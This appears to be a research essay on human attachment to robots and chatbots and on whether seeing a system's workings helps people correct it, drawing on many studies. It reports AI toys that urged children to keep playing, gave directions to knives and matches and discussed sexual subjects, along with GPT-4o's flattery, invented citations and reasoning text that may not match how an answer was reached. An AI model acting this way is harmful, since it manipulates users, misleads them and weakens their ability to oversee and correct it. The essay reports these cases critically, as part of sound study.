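People can find it unpleasant to switch off a machine even when it has no face or voice. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, had 40 students sort screws for about two minutes beside an industrial robot arm, then asked them to switch it off to prevent overheating. For half of the students, all the motors cut out at once and the arm collapsed. Seventeen of the 20 described what they saw in negative terms, such as "dying" or "lifeless". For the other half, the arm slowly folded in on itself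 before losing power, and only three of the 20 described this negatively.

The arm had no face, but unlike an ordinary factory machine, it nodded to the students when they sat down, and it leaned over the screws as if it were interested in them. The experiment therefore shows that movement alone can make a machine seem alive, but it doesn't show how people would feel about an arm that ignored them.

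The gentle shutdown also made the arm seem more likeable, lifelike and intelligent, although two of the three reported p-values fit only a one-sided test. People may be more willing to switch off a machine if nothing distressing follows, but they may also be more reluctant to do it again if the machine seems more alive. The students pressed the switch only once, before they saw either ending, so the experiment can't show which effect is stronger.

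### What owners do when a household robot fails

People who live with robots provide better evidence than ten-minute laboratory sessions, which are too short for people to become so attached to a machine that losing it is painful. Oberlender and Erel summarise interviews by Kamino and colleagues with robot owners and the companies that sell and repair robots. Owners often called repairs "treatment" or "hospitalization". Companies have responded by sending owners regular updates on repairs and offering a funeral if the robot cannot be repaired.

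Owners who think of a robot as a patient may send it for repair sooner than those who think of it as an appliance. But they may find it harder to accept a replacement, even when the fault is in the design and repair cannot fix it.

Owners can also adapt to a machine's faults. In *My Roomba Is Rambo* (2007), Sung and colleagues studied owners of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Those who had grown close to it enjoyed cleaning more and worked to make their homes suit it, for example by moving furniture out of its way. Such tolerance is sensible with a vacuum cleaner that gets stuck under a sofa, but it would be more worrying in someone who learned to phrase questions so that a medical chatbot stopped giving alarming answers.

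Attachment does not always stop people from putting a machine at risk. For a 2013 doctoral thesis, Julie Carpenter interviewed American military personnel who used robots to dispose of bombs. They described feeling angry and sad when a robot was destroyed, but said these feelings did not affect how they used the robots. They were judging their own conduct, and might have been reluctant to admit hesitating for a robot's sake. They also had a strong reason not to hesitate, since the alternative was to send a person.

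Nearly all household robots are small, so it is hard to learn from them whether smallness causes attachment. Oberlender and Erel describe a study by Carter and colleagues that also included a much larger robot, NASA's Mars rover Opportunity. It compared Twitter posts about the ends of Opportunity and two home robots, Jibo and Kuri, with posts about the deaths of celebrities and cats. People often used similar language for the robots and the humans, and most responses called the robots "you", "he" or "she" rather than "it".

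The rover Opportunity was about the size of a golf cart and had spent 15 years on Mars. Almost none of the people who mourned it had ever been near it. They knew it through photographs, news reports and a journalist's paraphrase of its last transmission, written as if the rover were speaking, that its battery was low and it was getting dark. A story about a machine can evidently produce public grief even when the machine is neither small nor nearby, although a sad post on Twitter is much weaker evidence of attachment than paying for a funeral.

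### Attachment to a model without a body

Large remote chatbots provide a stronger test, because people talk with them every day. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed the earlier GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend or a confidant. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o again, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and users protested again.

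GPT-4o ran in data centres and had no body, so the protests show that smallness is not necessary for attachment. They are little evidence of how common attachment is, because upset people post far more than indifferent people. Some who complained also had practical reasons, such as work they had built around the old model's style.

In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use. They recruited 300 people in the United States and Europe who used European data-protection law to obtain their full ChatGPT histories and then donated them. The histories contain about 825,000 exchanges, each made up of a user's message and the reply. GPT-4o labelled each exchange by whether the person was treating ChatGPT as an adviser, an assistant or a companion.

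| | Around May 2024 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Users with at least one companion-like exchange in the month | about 40% | nearly 70% |
| Average share of a user's exchanges that were companion-like | 5.7% | 9.1% |

The second row is a better guide than the first, although the first looks more dramatic. Someone who uses ChatGPT more often is more likely to have at least one companion-like exchange, even if their habits are otherwise the same. Across the whole collection, 14.2% of exchanges were companion-like, well above the average user's share at either date, which suggests that a minority of heavy users account for much of this use. Role-play made up 43% of companion-like conversations and mental health 24%, so the category includes both people playing a game and people looking for comfort.

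The share of active users who revealed some personal information in a given month also rose, from 60% to 70% early in the period to more than 90% later. People did so in more than 35% of companion-like exchanges, compared with 18% to 20% of the others. The share of ChatGPT's messages with human-like features, such as claims to be glad or sorry, rose from about 30% to 60%, while the rate at which users addressed it like a person stayed between 20% and 30%. The warmer tone seems to have come from the model rather than from its users.

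These figures are approximate, because GPT-4o had labelled the relationship correctly in 72% of the cases that Karnam and colleagues checked by hand. Donors needed at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days to take part, so all of them were regular users. More use as a companion does not by itself show attachment, because researchers cannot tell from the chat logs how people would feel if the system disappeared.

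In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI report a randomised trial that asked people directly about their feelings. They assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. They also assigned participants to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked.

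In the trial's best-known result, people who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less social with other people. This is a correlation, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond a daily minimum, and lonely people may have chosen to use it more. The researchers did randomly assign the chatbot's voices, which at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. This is some evidence against the idea that making a machine more lifelike always deepens dependence.

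### Toys and pendants that connect to a distant model

AI toys combine the two cases, because the child holds a soft bear or a small robot while the model that composes its answers usually runs in a data centre. The child has no obvious reason to think the voice comes from anywhere but the toy, and a parent who inspects the toy learns almost nothing about the model.

In November 2025, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of several such toys in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. One was FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o. It told testers where to find knives and matches, and in longer conversations it discussed sexual subjects in detail. Some toys also expressed dismay when the tester wanted to stop playing. This resembles Nao's plea, but a toy's listener may be five years old and could hear it every evening.

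FoloToy suspended sales, and OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models. The remote connection that made the bear hard for parents to judge also let OpenAI stop its model from answering in every Kumma at once. FoloToy resumed sales of the bear after a safety review. In January 2026 a California state senator proposed a four-year ban on the sale of toys containing AI chatbots.

Losing the same connection can disable a toy that works well. Embodied, which made an $800 children's robot called Moxie, announced in December 2024 that it was closing. Moxie depended on Embodied's servers and would stop talking when they shut down. Parents had to explain this to children who regarded the small robot in their bedroom as a friend and had probably never thought about the company that kept it running. Embodied later released software to help owners keep their robots running without its servers.

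Small wearable companions can still attract hostility. Friend is a pendant a few centimetres across that listens to its wearer and sends comments to their phone. When its maker advertised it heavily on the New York subway in 2025, people scrawled insults on the posters and urged readers to make real friends. Most of these critics had presumably never worn one, so their reaction does not show how owners feel about it.

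### How dependence affects correction

Attachment can make some people emotionally dependent on a system, while others depend on it for practical reasons. The two kinds of dependence affect different parts of correcting the system.

A person who is emotionally dependent on an AI system may notice its errors and still not want to change or stop it. Many GPT-4o users, for example, protested against losing the model even though it had a reputation for flattery, a fault OpenAI had reason to correct. They were not necessarily mistaken, since the new model might have served them worse, but their protests made it harder for OpenAI to withdraw the old one.

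People who depend on a system can find it hard to switch off even if they feel no affection for it. Suppose a clinic uses an AI system to write 40 referral letters a day, and the staff discover that it sometimes leaves out allergies. They would happily switch it off, but nobody has time to write the letters by hand. They may also take longer to notice the fault if they have stopped writing letters themselves and are no longer sure what a good one contains.

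The remedies differ as well. The clinic could keep a template for writing letters without the system and practise using it one day a month. That would not help someone who talks to a chatbot every night because they are lonely, but advance notice of a change, a chance to save their conversations, or other company might. A gentler ending, like the folding robot arm's, might also make a necessary shutdown easier to accept.

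Attachment can arguably improve oversight, because people who talk with a system every day know how it usually behaves and have a reason to complain when it changes. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after public complaints that it was overly flattering. Nobody recorded how attached the people who complained were, but regular users were in the best position to notice the difference, and indifferent users might not have complained.

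Karnam and colleagues' study of donated ChatGPT histories gives a reason for doubt. ChatGPT sometimes ended a reply with a question or an offer to continue. Users took up at least one such suggestion in 42.3% of companion-like conversations, compared with 34.4% when they treated it as an assistant and 25.3% when they treated it as an adviser. However, following a suggestion to keep talking is very different from believing a false answer, and GPT-4o labelled this behaviour correctly only 75% of the time.

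Familiarity also helps people notice errors that depart from a system's usual behavior, but not errors it has made from the start. A man who has told a chatbot about his daughter will notice at once if it gets her name wrong or suddenly sounds cold. But if it has given him the same wrong advice about his blood pressure since the first week, he will see no change to alert him.

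## Does seeing how a system works help people to correct it?

The main argument for legible systems is that people might catch an error by seeing how the system arrived at it. This could help even someone who has received the same wrong advice from a chatbot since the first week. But people have to read what the system shows them, understand it and compare it with the case in front of them, and they can fail at any of these steps.

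The best evidence comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), which reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. The experiments varied a model's size and its visibility separately, then measured whether people corrected its mistakes. None of the experiments on tall robots or distant computers did both.

### Pricing apartments with a model's help

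Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. They saw eight facts about each apartment, including floor area, number of bedrooms, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. Most also had help from a linear regression model, which multiplies each fact it uses by a fixed number and adds up the results. One version used only floor area and the number of bathrooms, adding $1,000 per square foot and $350,000 per bathroom. The other used all eight facts.

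The researchers showed these multipliers to half of the people who had a model and hid them from the other half. The small model had three parameters and the large one had nine, counting the constant that a regression adds to every prediction. The researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same price, with one exception near the end. Because the advice was the same, differences in behaviour came from how the model looked to people.

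The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. All participants practised on 10 apartments, learning the real price of each, and then saw 12 new ones. For each new apartment, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The table covers the first 10 new apartments, which were ordinary.

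| | Average error in guessing the model's price | Average gap between own price and the model's | Average error in own price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, workings shown | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight inputs, workings shown | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two inputs, workings hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, workings hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
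| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

Showing people a model's workings helped them predict its prices only when the model was small. People who saw the small model's workings made the best predictions. Those who saw the large model's workings made the worst, doing less well even than people who saw no workings.

Being able to predict the model did not make people follow it more closely. People with the small, visible model set prices no closer to the model's than people with the large, hidden one did (p = 0.5). Staying closer would have improved their prices on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than any of the groups. They said they were more confident in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but the second experiment found no clear difference in confidence.

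The last two apartments tested whether people would correct the model. Both had one bedroom and too many bathrooms. The researchers invented the more extreme one, which had three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model priced it $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. Anyone who noticed the problem could correct it by entering a lower price.

People who could see the model's workings priced this apartment at about $1.43 million on average, compared with $1.30 million among those who could not (p = 0.003). People without a model gave lower prices than both groups. The model's advice therefore moved both groups' prices towards its mistake, and seeing the workings moved them further. The number of inputs had no strong effect on whether people caught the mistake.

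For the other unusual apartment, a real one with two bathrooms, people's estimates were about equally close to the model's price whether or not they saw the model's workings. But the estimates of those who saw the workings were further from the apartment's actual sale price.

The difference for the three-bathroom apartment was modest, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. But it appeared again in the second experiment, at about a third of a standard deviation. In that experiment, 750 new people saw the same apartments with all the prices divided by 10, in case New York prices had confused the first group.

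### Why the workings might hide a mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. One is anchoring, the tendency of people to stay close to a number they have just seen. In the first two experiments, each person's guess of the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they entered their own price. People who could not see the workings wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed low and had a low number in front of them. People who understood the small model correctly expected it to predict a high price, and may have anchored on that number.

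The other explanation is information overload. The multipliers may have drawn people's attention away from the apartment, so fewer noticed the three bathrooms.

The third experiment changed the order, so that its 1,000 participants priced all 12 apartments before they learned that a model existed. They then saw its predictions and revised their prices. The researchers measured the revisions by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the model's prediction as a share of the gap between that prediction and their first price. Again, people gave no more weight to the small, visible model than to the large, hidden one.

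This time, seeing how the system worked did not make people worse at correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment. In an earlier version of the paper, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) report p = 0.85 for the comparison. With about 800 people in the four main groups, the experiment had nearly an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the first experiment's, and would almost certainly have detected one as large as the second's. Committing to a price first therefore seems to have prevented the effect, perhaps because it made people look properly at each apartment.

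A visible model can also change how people make their own estimates. In a pilot for this experiment, people who had the small, visible model began to price new apartments much as it would, before seeing its prediction. They seem to have learned its rule. This is useful for ordinary apartments, but someone who has come to believe that every bathroom adds $350,000 no longer has an independent view that would help them notice when a third bathroom doesn't add that much.

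The fourth experiment tested the overload explanation. Its 800 participants all used the two-input model and did not guess its predictions, which removed the anchor. For the odd apartments, the researchers warned half the participants in red text that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asked them to take it into account. They also added an even odder apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

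| Average price given | Workings shown | Workings hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet, no message | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| 726 square feet, message | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet, no message | $1.03 million | $0.92 million |
| 350 square feet, message | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, people who saw the workings again gave higher prices for both apartments (p < 0.001 for each). Anchoring on a guess cannot explain this, because nobody had made one. With the message, the gap closed for the larger apartment. For the smaller one, the gap shrank to about $50,000 and was no longer significant (p = 0.10), but this shrinkage could easily be chance, judging from the reported averages and test results.

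Overload fits these results, but if numbers on the screen distract people, they should overlook the bathrooms more often with eight numbers than with two. The first experiments showed no strong effect of that kind. The workings may also make the price seem justified. A high price for a cramped apartment looks less odd beside a sum that includes $1,050,000 for bathrooms. The researchers didn't record where people looked or ask them to think aloud, so they cannot tell distraction from persuasion. The difference matters to a designer, who could prevent distraction by hiding the numbers until someone asks for them, but would have to counter persuasion by giving people a reason to doubt the rule.

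### From apartments to AI systems

In two experiments and half of a third experiment, people corrected the visible model less than the hidden one, even though the visible model was small. This goes against the claim that people think more clearly about small, open systems, which predicts that they would correct the small, visible model best. At the least, seeing how a model works does not automatically lead people to correct it.

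The apartment model is very different from a chatbot, however. Its workings fit on one line, but nobody could usefully display the billions of parameters in a language model. A chatbot instead shows users text about its reasoning. The participants were lay people who had never used the model, spent one short session with it and received a fixed payment regardless of accuracy. An estate agent who had used it for a year would have seen several odd apartments and might have learned that it overvalues bathrooms. All the odd apartments in the study also triggered that one fault.

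The researchers themselves did benefit from seeing the model's workings. They designed the three-bathroom apartment after reading the multipliers and realising that the model would misprice it. With a hidden model, they would have had to search for faults by trial and error. They were inspecting the model while their participants were pricing an apartment, so it isn't surprising that the same numbers helped one task and hindered the other. Publishing a system's workings may therefore improve oversight by auditors and developers even if it does nothing for the people who use the system every day.

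### Thinking first, and explanations that are cheap to check

The benefit of committing to an answer first also appears in research on explanations. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had missed the main source of carbohydrate. Its explanation listed every ingredient it had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have seen what was missing.

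Some people saw the advice and explanation at once. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think: they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click to see it. Another group had no AI. The table compares how the groups did on the meals that the AI got wrong.

| | Explanation shown at once | Designs that made people think | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
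| Picked the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI's wrong advice | 64% | 48% | – |
| Made a different mistake | 27% | 26% | – |

Overreliance fell by a quarter (p = 0.003), but people still did much worse on these meals than those who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than having to wait.

Across all the meals, people who had to think did no better than those who saw the explanation at once (57% and 56% right). The AI gave wrong advice on a quarter of the meals, so these figures imply that when its advice was right, people who had to think picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for the others. Those who had to think caught more of the AI's errors but also rejected more of its good advice. On the meals that the AI got wrong, the designs significantly improved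 performance on the whole task, including choosing a replacement, only for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. A designer who judged these systems by trust ratings would have been using a measure associated with missed errors.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued that explanations often fail to help because people weigh the benefit of checking against the effort, and many explanations take about as much effort to check as the task itself. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was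 wrong.

The highlighted path made no difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, but reduced it in mazes of 50 by 50. A maze that large is hard to solve, but it is much easier to follow a coloured line and see whether it crosses a wall. In the later experiments, explanations reduced overreliance more when they took less effort to check, and people overrelied less when a correct answer earned them more money. The participants in the apartment experiments had no such incentive.

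Suppose a system is wrong one time in 10, each wrong answer creates an hour of extra work, and a check catches four errors out of five. Each check then saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 60 = 4.8 minutes on average. A two-minute check is therefore worth making, but people who skip a ten-minute check are not being careless, even though they will sometimes accept a wrong answer. If the system were wrong one time in 100, even the two-minute check would take more time than it saved, unless the errors were very serious.

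The maze task also explains part of what went wrong in the apartment task. People could see at once that a path through a wall was wrong. The multipliers were a complete and true explanation of the model's price, but they only let people check its arithmetic. To judge whether a third bathroom is really worth $350,000, people would have needed to know the market.

### Sources, confidence and displayed reasoning

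These experiments used simulated systems and took place before most people had tried a chatbot. A language model can attach a list of sources, a statement of confidence or a page of reasoning to any answer, right or wrong. Recent experiments have had more encouraging results for sources than for statements of confidence or reasoning.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that providing sources reduced people's overreliance on wrong answers and helped them rely on right ones. This is a better result than in the meal experiment, where greater caution also led people to reject some good advice. The benefit presumably depends on the sources being real and relevant.

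Whether seeing how a system works helps people to correct it also depends on whether they look. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) describes an experiment in which 83 of the 197 people whose chatbot gave citations (42%) checked at least one. People who checked more citations trusted the answers less. Sceptical people may be more likely to check, or checking may have turned up poor citations and made people sceptical. When people checked citations that the researchers had chosen at random, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations. Most people who were given citations never checked any, so they could not have found out that a citation was irrelevant.

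People looked much more often in a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Participants saw a claim, a model's verdict and the model's certainty, and had to accept or decline the verdict. They could click to reveal two passages of evidence. Of the participants, 64% opened both passages for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Checking was the purpose of the task and took only a click or two, which is rarely true when someone asks a chatbot a question in passing.

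Some of these participants also saw a written explanation of either the verdict or the model's uncertainty, and neither kind was more useful than the other. Participants found the explanations especially useful when the model was right or highly certain, which is when they least needed help.

A statement of confidence takes almost no effort to read, but it helps only if the stated confidence is low when the system is wrong. In the meal experiment, one group saw a percentage whenever the AI's confidence in its suggestion was low, and this group did not do significantly better than people who saw only the explanation. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) notes that people often judge a model's reasoning by whether it seems plausible rather than whether it is correct, and that explanations can make a system seem more reliable even when they are wrong. This is a serious problem for displayed reasoning,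 because language models write plausible text whether or not it supports the answer. The highlighted path in the maze experiments always matched the suggested exit, but a chatbot's written steps may not be the ones that led to its answer.

Mistakes in the visible steps can also make people less likely to follow a correct answer. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) tested a model that first identifies named features in an input, then uses them to classify it. People could see which features the model had identified. Each mistake among them multiplied the odds that a person would follow a correct classification by 0.72. If someone would otherwise follow it 80% of the time, two visible mistakes would lower that to about 67%. The effect nearly disappeared when people could correct the features themselves. This analysis was exploratory, with a p-value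 of 0.042, so it needs repeating.

Professionals may respond to explanations much as lay people do. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), software engineers gave an AI system an average trust score of 3.99 out of 5 when its comments on code came with full explanations, and 3.41 when they came with little or no explanation. The score doesn't measure whether the engineers caught more of the system's mistakes.

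People may miss an error that is visible to them, or notice it and be unable to fix it. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) studied people with little experience of making charts as they used ChatGPT to make them. Participants missed some of the flaws visible on the screen. One called the charts "very understandable" and reported high trust, although the charts contained an average of 2.4 design flaws. Others noticed a problem and made it worse. One participant asked for a small change to make a chart easier to read and found that it ruined the whole chart. Someone who doesn't know what a good chart looks like may struggle to notice a flaw or repair it.

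In all of these tasks, a researcher could tell better answers from worse ones. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) points out that most studies of reliance on language models ask factual or exam-style questions, while many daily decisions involve trade-offs that depend on a person's circumstances. If someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a job, a researcher can't score the advice as right or wrong. Displayed reasoning might be more useful for such decisions, because the person can at least see, for example, that the chatbot gave great weight to salary and none to the commute. This is a guess that these experiments don't test.

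### Students who say they understand ChatGPT

General knowledge of how AI systems work might help people more than seeing how a system produced one answer. The main evidence is the survey in which Edinburgh students who said they understood language models trusted ChatGPT slightly less than the others did. This link remained after Bouyzourn and Birch controlled for how often the students used ChatGPT and how familiar they were with such models (p = 0.044).

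Students who used ChatGPT more than once a week trusted it more, rating their trust at an average of 3.43 out of 5, compared with 2.85 among the rest. This gap was larger than the one for understanding. If regular use makes people trust a system more and knowledge makes them trust it less, both effects might apply to someone who runs a model at home and tinkers with it every day.

The result for understanding is also weaker than it sounds. The students rated their own understanding, and nobody tested what they knew. Computer science students, who presumably knew more than most, trusted ChatGPT about as much as everyone else (3.29 compared with 3.11, p = 0.31). Understanding may mean knowing what a particular system gets wrong, which a computing degree doesn't necessarily teach.

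The link counts against the view that people who learn how language models work generally come to trust them more, but a correlation can't show which came first. One postgraduate told the researchers that he had begun to trust ChatGPT for gathering information, then looked up its references and found that they didn't exist. He also credited his caution to knowing how such models work. But a student could equally well find a fake reference first, then read about language models to learn why it happened.

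To test whether learning how language models work makes people better at checking a model's answers, a researcher could teach the subject to a randomly chosen half of a class. Everyone would then check the same answers, some of them wrong, and the researcher would count the errors each half caught and the right answers each half rejected.

The survey also gives reason for caution about errors that are easy to check. ChatGPT is well known to invent references, and anyone can look one up in a minute or two. Students gave it some of their lowest trust ratings for producing citations. Yet those who trusted its references tended to trust it most overall, and this was the strongest predictor of general trust that the researchers measured.

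### When visibility helps

The experiments suggest that seeing how a system works helps people correct it when they have something to check it against. People could use the walls in the maze task and the passages of evidence in the fact-checking task. Blind people who use an app to describe photographs have much less to check against. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 of them for 10 days. The app's replies were typically about 10 times as long as what the participants had typed or said. The participants wanted to control the length and to have some way to verify answers when the stakes were high. A longer description from the same app would not have let them verify its answers, because they couldn't compare it with the picture.

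People also need time to check a system's work and a reason to do so. Someone who can check an answer in 10 seconds may do it out of habit, but few people will read three pages of reasoning to confirm a restaurant's opening hours. Designers can make checking quicker, for example by linking to the exact sentence in a source rather than to a long document. They can also ask people to give their own answer before seeing the system's, or to wait for it, as Buçinca and colleagues did, though users may object to the delay if most of the advice is good.

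Finally, people have to know where to look for errors. The red message about bathrooms improved people's price estimates more than the multipliers did, and it helped whether or not they could see how the model worked. But the researchers could write that message only because they already knew which apartments the model would misprice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to flag unusual cases. That model would miss some, and users accustomed to its warnings might then assume that any case without a warning was fine.

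A parent who asks a phone about a child's medicine at midnight would struggle to judge a page of reasoning about body weight and absorption. If the phone instead showed the dosing table from the medicine's leaflet, with the row for the child's weight marked, the parent could compare it with the box in a few seconds.

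## What happens when people notice a system that had been hidden?

The people who priced apartments, solved mazes and checked facts in those experiments knew that a model was advising them. In ordinary life, people often use a system without knowing it exists, so they have no reason to look for its mistakes. If they find out, they may stop trusting it, or they may get better at using it.

### Should computers fade from view?

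*The Computer for the 21st Century* (Mark Weiser, 1991) makes the best-known case for computers that nobody notices. Weiser, who worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, wanted every room to contain hundreds of small, linked computers that people would use as unconsciously as they read a street sign. He compared them to electric motors. Around 1900, a typical factory had a single engine that drove all its machines through shafts and pulleys. Motors later became so small and cheap that an ordinary car contained 22 of them. An attentive driver might notice each one start, but would gain nothing by it.

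This argument conflates two reasons for not noticing something. People overlook a street sign because they have learned to read it without effort, and anyone who doubts what it says can look again. They overlook a computer inside a wall because it is hidden, so they can't check it by looking again.

Weiser warned that hundreds of linked computers able to sense the people near them could make earlier totalitarian states look like anarchy, though he thought encryption could protect people if designers included it from the start. He also remarked, while discussing software updates, that it might be impossible to find all the computers in a room. That would make correction harder too, because people couldn't switch off the computers they hadn't found.

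In *Seamful and Seamless Design in Ubiquitous Computing* (2003), Chalmers and MacColl objected that many engineers had taken Weiser's idea to mean that systems should be "seamless", with parts that fit together so smoothly that users never notice the joins or the limits of each part. According to Chalmers and MacColl, Weiser himself called seamlessness misleading and wanted "beautiful seams". Their example is the mobile phone. It shows its signal strength, so a caller with a weak signal can walk to a window. It usually doesn't show when it switches masts, and few callers would want to know.

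Chalmers and MacColl had made the opposite mistake in their own work, by showing uncertain positions as exact points. Visitors to a Glasgow exhibition carried a handheld computer that sensed their position, while companions joined them through virtual reality or a website. A shared map showed where everyone was. But only half of the sensor's readings were accurate to within 0.52 metres, and a visitor's position on the map sometimes jumped by as much as two metres. Companions had to work out which exhibit the visitor was looking at by talking. Chalmers and MacColl concluded that a blurred area on the map might have been more useful than a point.

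They list four ways a designer can present uncertain information: show only what is known to be correct, show everything as if it were correct, show the uncertainty, or exploit it, for instance to make users stop and think. A chatbot that states a guess and a fact in the same confident tone is showing everything as if it were correct.

Chalmers and MacColl also describe two video links between offices, which bear more directly on the claim that people do better with modest, open machines. Xerox used cheap, visible equipment that staff could easily move, and the result was reportedly wonderful. Bellcore, a telephone research company, used expensive equipment to imitate a face-to-face meeting, and the result was disappointing. Harrison and Dourish, who compared the two in 1996, thought Bellcore's staff could not adapt the system and make it their own. The comparison is suggestive, but the two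 companies also differed in many other ways that could explain the results.

*Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) applies the same thinking to AI. It argues that hiding a system's limits can lead people to accept its output uncritically, and that showing well-chosen limits helps them challenge the system or adapt it. No system reveals everything, which is why, as *PatchLens* (2026) notes, Inman and Ribes deny that seamless and seamful design are rivals. Designers have to decide which parts to show, and that depends on what people do once they have seen them.

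### The stories that Facebook left out

Facebook's News Feed shows users only some of what their friends post. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 users in and around Champaign, Illinois, to learn how many knew this. The interviews took place between April and November 2013, according to Social Science Space. Twenty-five of the users (62.5%) believed the feed showed everything their friends posted. If they missed a story, they assumed they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

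People who knew about the filter used Facebook more actively than those who did not. They opened it 27 times a day on average, compared with seven, although habits varied widely. They had not been members for noticeably longer, did not have noticeably more friends, and did not have a more heavily filtered feed. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filter, probably because Facebook told them how many people each of their posts had reached. All six people who had never adjusted their feed's settings thought the feed was complete. Adjusting the settings may have taught people about the filter, but people who already knew about it also had more reason to adjust them.

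The researchers then showed participants everything their friends had posted over up to a week, beside the posts that had reached their feed. Fifteen of the 25 who had not known about the filter were very surprised by the length of the full list. Eleven found they had misjudged their friends. Seven of them had thought that friends who never appeared in the feed didn't post, and some participants had concluded that a friend did not feel close to them.

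These participants had noticed an effect of the filter but wrongly attributed it to a friend, so they revised their opinion of the friend instead of the feed. Someone who does not know that a system is at work can be observant and still revise the wrong belief.

Seeing the missing stories annoyed or angered 19 of the 40 participants. But when the researchers let them rearrange a sample of 10 shown and 10 hidden stories, they moved only 17% on average, or three or four stories. Many of the hidden stories were birthday greetings or chat between other people. Participants were less satisfied with how often their friends' stories appeared, and moved 43% of their friends between the categories "rarely shown", "sometimes shown" and "mostly shown". By the end of the session, 21 of the 40 had come to appreciate the filter.

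Two to six months later, the researchers emailed everyone, and 30 people replied. Of these, 24 were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and six were less satisfied. One of the six no longer trusted it to show her everything she wanted to know.

Their behaviour had changed more than their satisfaction. Twenty-one said they now tried to influence what Facebook showed them. Thirteen had started using the feed's settings, mostly to sort stories by date, and 10 had changed how they dealt with friends, for example by "liking" posts more selectively. One person had stopped using Facebook because she felt it had lied to her.

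Eslami and colleagues report that 83% of the 30 people changed their behaviour, but also that nine reported no change in how they used Facebook, which would make the figure 70%. If the 10 people who never replied changed nothing, the share of the original 40 falls to between 53% and 63%. The study also had no comparison group and relied on self-reports. Even so, the pattern supports treating trust and correction separately, because most of these people began trying to correct the feed without becoming unhappy with it.

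Many users who tried to change what Facebook showed them were guessing how to do it. At the time, Facebook used nearly 100,000 factors to select stories, and users couldn't clearly tell whether withholding a "like" had made any difference. Eslami and colleagues mention other users who blocked new mothers because they thought the mothers posted too many baby pictures, when the pictures actually filled the feed because they were popular. Sorting by date was a better remedy because anyone could see from the order of the stories whether it had worked.

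### A model inside the phone

Facebook's filter runs on the company's computers, so the study cannot show whether people overlooked it because it was remote or because nothing on the screen revealed it. In *Impressively Scary*, West, Cagiltay and colleagues (2025) studied models that are also hidden but run on users' own phones. TikTok and Instagram use these models to analyse what appears in the camera or in photographs. The researchers took the apps apart to find the models, then let 21 people try them on their own faces and surroundings.

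| | TikTok's model | Instagram's model |
|---|---|---|
| When it runs | Whenever the app's camera is open | When someone selects a photo for a Reel (a short video), even if they never post it |
| What it produces | Estimates of age and gender | Scores for more than 500 concepts |
| Common complaint | It runs without notice or consent | Its output is excessive and seems random |
| Participants who preferred it | 10 | 7 |

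Before the demonstration, participants expected the apps to learn mainly from what they liked, searched for and followed. The researchers asked them at which of four moments the apps might use AI. Ten people chose all four, but only one of the other 11 chose the moment when someone opens a photo. One man reasoned that the company could not receive anything from a photo he had not posted. He had not considered that the company's model might already be on his phone.

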